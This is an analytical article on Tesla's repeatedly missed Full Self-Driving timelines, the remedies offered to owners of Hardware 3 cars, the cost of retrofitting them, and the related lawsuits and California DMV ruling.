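Musk's January forecast turned out to be largely right for the ride service. Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin by June 2025 and had removed the monitors from some cars seven months later, so the driverless service was about half a year late rather than five years late. The failures of 2017 and 2020 were a poor guide to how close it was.

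Musk defends the wait for unsupervised driving on customers' cars as caution. He said in April 2026 that Tesla would release it gradually, once it felt that "a particular geography is confirmed to be safe", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). He also thought it made no sense to deploy it at large scale while "major architectural improvements" to the software were due in version 15.

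Musk was referring to a particular version that he expected to make the cars significantly safer, and a company can reasonably wait for such a version. Electrek goes a bit too far when it calls this a moving goalpost on the grounds that software always has another improvement coming. But the critics' prediction has held up so far, because Tesla has now released the version Musk was referring to and customers are waiting for a further date.

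Their other complaint is about evidence. According to Electrek, Musk said in April that version 15 would far exceed human safety, after saying much the same about version 12 in 2023 and version 14 in 2025. Tesla does publish crash comparisons, and at the December meeting it said that cars using FSD had one-ninth as many major accidents as the US average. But a driver was watching the road in those cars, so the figure measures the software and the driver together and doesn't show what would happen if the driver stopped watching.

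Many details of the recent record come from Electrek, which is openly scornful of Musk's dates. Its harsher remarks about his motives deserve some skepticism, but its account of the dates is reliable because Musk and Elluswamy gave them on recorded earnings calls.

### Why the dates were too early

Optimism is the most charitable explanation, and some evidence supports it. Musk has missed dates that had little to do with selling FSD, and Hetzner compares his self-driving forecasts with his plan to cut $2 trillion from the federal budget. The self-driving forecasts were also all too early, as an optimist's would be. Optimism explains less well why Musk didn't learn from his misses. After five or six of them, even an optimist could have allowed for the pattern and doubled his estimate of the time needed.

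Musk and Tesla also seem to have misjudged the difficulty of handling rare situations. Common driving mistakes show up every few miles, so engineers can find many examples and train the network to avoid them. Once those are gone, the remaining failures might occur once in 10,000 miles, then once in 100,000. After each tenfold improvement, engineers need about ten times as much driving to observe the same number of failures. A car can therefore seem nearly finished to anyone who rides in it for a week, including Musk, when most of the work remains.

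In January 2025, Musk celebrated a rise from 85 to 724 highway miles per critical intervention, in data that owners had collected. Hetzner reported that city mileage in the same data had risen only from 21 to 40, while Waymo's cars had averaged 17,311 miles between interventions in 2023. The two counts use different definitions, but even if Tesla had kept nearly doubling its city figure every six months, it would have needed more than four years to reach Waymo's. Tesla started a ride service much sooner by restricting where the cars went, which it can't do for a product that is supposed to drive anywhere.

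Musk's explanations have moved in this direction. In April 2026 he named complex intersections, bad road markings and weather as reasons for the slow release. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla is now building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, years after Musk dismissed self-driving that depends on maps as brittle. In January 2026, Musk said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data for safe unsupervised driving. By December its customers had driven over 18 billion miles with FSD, and their cars still needed supervision.

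A near date also helps Tesla sell its self-driving package, which is worth more to a buyer who expects it to work next year than to one who expects it in ten years. It also supports the share price. Hetzner called autonomy one of the leading reasons investors valued Tesla at $1.3 trillion in January 2025, more than the rest of the car industry combined. The supervised product has since become a substantial business. According to 苏, Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, including people who paid once up front, and more than three-quarters of new cars delivered in North America came with a subscription.

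In October 2025, nine months after conceding that Hardware 3 needed a new computer, Musk told investors that a software update would turn the millions of Teslas already on the road into "full self-driving cars", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. Tesla had built enough Hardware 4 cars by then for this to be possible, if the company was right about what Hardware 4 could do. But he didn't mention the roughly four million cars for which it was false, and investors and owners could easily have thought he meant the whole fleet.

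None of this shows that Musk disbelieved his dates when he gave them. The record would look the same if he was sincere and had a strong financial reason to stay optimistic. In the early years, he seems mostly to have misjudged the problem, as did many others working on self-driving cars. That excuse is weaker for the forecasts since July 2025, because by then Tesla had been missing dates for nearly a decade and could see every day from its own ride service how much care driverless operation takes. Tesla probably kept giving near dates in large part because they were commercially valuable.

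## What owners of Hardware 3 cars have been offered

By early December 2026, Tesla had not announced a price or a start date for replacing the computer in Hardware 3 cars. Since the concession of January 2025, Musk has also offered people who had bought FSD a discounted trade-in and a transfer of FSD to a new car.

| When | Offer | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A new computer | Which computer, when, and whether cameras were included |
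| April 2025 to March 2026 | Transfer of FSD to a new Tesla | Little, since Tesla published the terms |
| April 2026 | A discounted trade-in for a car with Hardware 4 | Size of the discount and start date |
| April 2026 | A retrofit of computer and cameras | Price, start date and locations |
| December 2026 | Transfer of FSD to a new car, with a discount | Size of the discount, start date and conditions |

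### The transfer programme

Tesla let customers who took delivery of a new Tesla between 24 April 2025 and 31 March 2026 transfer FSD to it from their current car, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Free FSD Transfer Is Ending* (2026). Tesla had not designed the offer as a remedy for Hardware 3, but new Teslas had Hardware 4 by then, so an owner who could afford another car could get the newer computer without paying for FSD twice.

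The old car lost FSD, which presumably lowered its resale value. Tesla's customer page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program*, says that an owner can't reverse a transfer or transfer FSD to another person's account.

On 20 January 2026, Tesla began allowing FSD transfers for customers who had only ordered a car by 31 March. Overnight on 27–28 February, it went back to requiring delivery by that date, without announcing the change. Electrek's *Tesla changes FSD transfer rules again, screwing over Cybertruck AWD buyers* reports that this shut out thousands of people waiting for an all-wheel-drive Cybertruck. In Australia, the offer also ended on 31 March, but the terms on Tesla's *Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfers* page required only an order by then.

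Three weeks later, on 22 April, Musk told shareholders that Hardware 3 could not achieve Unsupervised FSD. In January 2025 he had promised FSD buyers a new computer, which gave them good reason to keep their cars and wait. Those who waited missed the chance to transfer FSD to a new car, then learned that installing the computer would also require new cameras and a network of workshops that Tesla had not built.

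### From April to December 2026

On the April call, Musk said Tesla was offering FSD buyers "a discounted trade-in for cars that have AI4 hardware" and would also offer to replace the computer and cameras in their existing cars. He said service centres would be too slow for this, so Tesla would have to set up "micro-factories", small production lines for the conversion, in major metropolitan areas (Alvarez's transcript). He had said in October 2024 that the retrofit would be free, but he didn't repeat this on the April call.

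Musk added that over time it would make sense to convert all Hardware 3 cars, because they could then join the Robotaxi fleet. That would include cars whose owners never paid for FSD. But he was describing a step that might eventually benefit Tesla, and owners can't hold the company to it.

In July 2026, Tesla still gave no timetable and pointed to a later computer. Its next computer, AI5, should enter volume production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 刘. AI5 may not be meant for cars. In a question on the April call, a shareholder noted that Musk had recently assigned it to the Optimus robot and a supercomputer, a month after assigning it to the Robotaxi.

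Shareholders tried again before the October earnings call, using Say, a platform where they can submit questions and vote for them with their shares. In one question, they asked when owners would know whether they could upgrade for free, and when Tesla would provide "a clear plan". It ranked fifth, with 557 votes representing 652,900 shares. Travis Axelrod, the head of investor relations, read nine questions from the platform, including some that ranked lower, but not this one. Lambert reports that nobody on the call, including the analysts, mentioned Hardware 3 or a retrofit.

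At the shareholder meeting of 3 December, an owner asked Musk whether people who had bought FSD for a Hardware 3 car could move it to a new car with Hardware 4 and get a discount for their years of waiting. Musk said yes. He gave no amount, date or conditions, and there was no news of the micro-factories at the meeting, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026).

Tesla had not updated its transfer page to reflect Musk's remark. The page describes the programme as "no longer available", and *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (Hale, 2026) reports that two days after the meeting it still gave 31 March as the end date. A company can take more than two days to update a web page, so this doesn't mean that Tesla has refused. But an owner who went to a showroom that week had only Musk's word to rely on.

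The transfer part of the December offer would largely restore what Tesla had withdrawn eight months earlier. Without a transfer, the buyer of a new car now has to subscribe to FSD (Electrek (2026)). At $99 a month, that comes to $5,940 over five years, less than many Hardware 3 owners originally paid for FSD. Owners would save the subscription fees only if they bought a new car, which would still need a driver who watches the road, at least until Tesla meets its 2027 target for customers' cars.

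Schock considers the April retrofit plan practically dropped. Tesla has not withdrawn it, but I don't expect owners to plan around it. Tesla also has a financial reason to prefer trade-ins. It reported an automotive margin of about 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, excluding regulatory credits. That is roughly $7,700 on a $40,000 car, so Tesla could still profit from the sale after a $3,000 discount. A free retrofit brings in no money until the car earns some another way.

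### What a retrofit involves

Moving a car to Hardware 4 is a larger job than the earlier free replacement, in which Tesla mostly swapped one computer for another.

A technician has to remove the computer and then the cameras, which sit behind the windscreen, in the door pillars, in the front wings and at the back. This requires taking off trim in several parts of the car. The new cameras are sharper, so their cables must carry more data, and the plugs on the old wiring must fit the new parts. Otherwise, the car needs adapters or new cables.

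The software then has to be set up for the new parts. Pairing registers the computer to the car and records which model, cameras and paid features the car has. The cameras also need calibrating, because the software uses each camera's position and direction to judge distances and angles. Finally, Tesla has to keep supplying software for a combination of older body and newer electronics that it never built in its factories.

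An independent conversion of a 2022 Model 3 in August 2026 is evidence that people outside Tesla can do the physical work on at least one kind of car. It's a poor guide to the cost of converting many cars, since an enthusiast can spend any number of hours on one. It also doesn't show whether an older Model S or Model X, with different wiring, would be as easy to convert, or whether Tesla would keep updating cars that others had converted.

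Musk's case for micro-factories is reasonable. Tesla has not published how long a conversion takes, but assuming five hours of labour each, converting 500,000 cars would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 technicians. Service centres would have to do this on top of their ordinary repairs.

### How many cars, and at what cost

Tesla doesn't publish how many owners of the roughly four million Hardware 3 cars bought FSD.

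The company's customer figures give a rough ceiling. In April 2026, the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, reported nearly 1.3 million paid FSD customers worldwide. That count includes subscribers and people with Hardware 4, so the number who bought FSD outright for a Hardware 3 car must be well below it. (The later total of about 1.7 million is a worse guide, because most of the recent growth came from subscriptions.)

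A retrofit would cost $3,000 to $5,000 a car, according to an outside estimate. The second row below is for a case in which one in ten Hardware 3 owners bought FSD, a share chosen purely for illustration.

| Cars converted | At $3,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $300 million | $500 million |
| 400,000 (one in ten) | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1.3 million (the ceiling) | $3.9 billion | $6.5 billion |
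| 4 million (all) | $12 billion | $20 billion |

Tesla could afford the lower figures, since it planned to spend more than $25 billion on factories, AI and other investments in 2026. Bloomberg Law expected redress to be costly, and a programme that covered every buyer would be. But the expense alone doesn't explain why Tesla has not started with a few thousand cars.

A retrofit would also cost Tesla less than a refund in many cases. 快科技 reports that some Hardware 3 owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for FSD. Even a $5,000 retrofit would cost less than refunding one of those owners.

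Tesla's executives have not pointed to any money set aside for Musk's promise to these owners. Taneja mentioned none in his prepared remarks in April, and the subject never came up in October. Under US accounting rules, a company records a liability for a future cost that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. Tesla could argue that it can't estimate the cost because the programme has no price, date or count of eligible cars. That argument gets weaker the longer Musk repeats the promise, since Tesla decides when to settle those terms.

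Taneja reported about $230 million in one-time benefits in that quarter from lowering the amount reserved for warranty repairs. Nothing ties that reserve to Hardware 3, and a warranty reserve normally covers broken parts, not upgrades. For scale, $230 million would pay for 46,000 to 77,000 retrofits.

### Who is left out

Subscribers have received no promise comparable to Musk's offers to FSD buyers. They have lost less than the buyers, since they paid month by month for software that worked under supervision, and they can cancel.

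Musk has offered nothing to owners who never paid for FSD beyond his remark about eventually converting every car. Their loss is harder to measure because it is in the car's value rather than in a payment for software.

It's also unclear whether people who bought a used car with FSD already on it qualify. According to Tesla's transfer page, the package stays with the car when the owner sells it to a third party. Musk's phrase "customers that have bought FSD" could mean the original owner, who paid Tesla, or the current one.

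### The California class action

The US class action over the 2016 hardware claim includes subscribers. In the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed two groups to sue as classes. Both groups consist of people who bought or leased a Tesla from the company, paid separately for FSD by purchase or subscription, and either got the car in California or now live there.

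One group had paid between 20 October 2016 and 19 May 2017. The other had paid between then and 31 July 2024 and had opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hardware 3 arrived in 2019, so its owners could only belong to the second group. Customers seldom opt out of such clauses, so the case probably covered at most a small share of Hardware 3 owners. Lin left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, and owners who had bought neither package were never part of the case.

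The plaintiffs allege that Tesla misled them by saying the cars had the hardware for full self-driving. They are suing for fraud, negligence and false advertising; Judge Lin dismissed the warranty claims in 2024. They want their FSD payments back, arguing that Tesla delivered no safe, reliable self-driving feature and therefore nothing of value. That argument seems too strong, since many people now pay monthly for the supervised version.

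The plaintiffs' evidence concerns sensors more than the Hardware 3 computer. Their expert argues that all the cars are limited by cameras that perform poorly in bad weather and by the lack of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This argument let the plaintiffs treat every hardware version alike. It also means that Musk's admission about Hardware 3, which the order quotes, would not by itself prove their case for owners of other versions.

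Tesla denies the claims. It points out that its website made self-driving conditional on "validation and regulatory approval" and that its manuals described driver assistance. Lin replied that a buyer could accept both points and still believe the hardware was sufficient. Tesla also argued that many of the claims came too late.

Tesla's most successful argument was that nobody could show who had read the statement. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its website, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin was not persuaded, because most visitors weren't there to buy FSD and anyone spending thousands of dollars on it would probably read the page describing it. Tesla made the same argument to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 31 August 2026 (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

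The appeals court agreed with Tesla on 16 October and threw out Lin's order. Its three judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the ruling left open whether the advertising was false, and the lawsuit is still pending. But the ruling is a serious setback for the buyers. Lin had noted that each person's loss was small compared with the cost of suing, so many will probably not sue on their own.

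### California's marketing case and claims abroad

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought its own case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it found that Tesla had used both names misleadingly. Tesla could avoid a suspension of sales by either no longer using the name Autopilot for its driver assistance or confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

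Tesla responded that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". A spokesperson declined to explain how the company knew that. The remark also seems inconsistent with a lawsuit that customers had been pursuing since 2022, although that lawsuit is about hardware, whereas the DMV's case was about product names.

Tesla dropped the name Autopilot from its California marketing, having already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that Tesla would therefore avoid suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The case changed what Tesla may tell future buyers in the state, but its remedies gave existing owners no money or new computer.

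Owners in Australia and the Netherlands are pursuing claims of their own. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts there.
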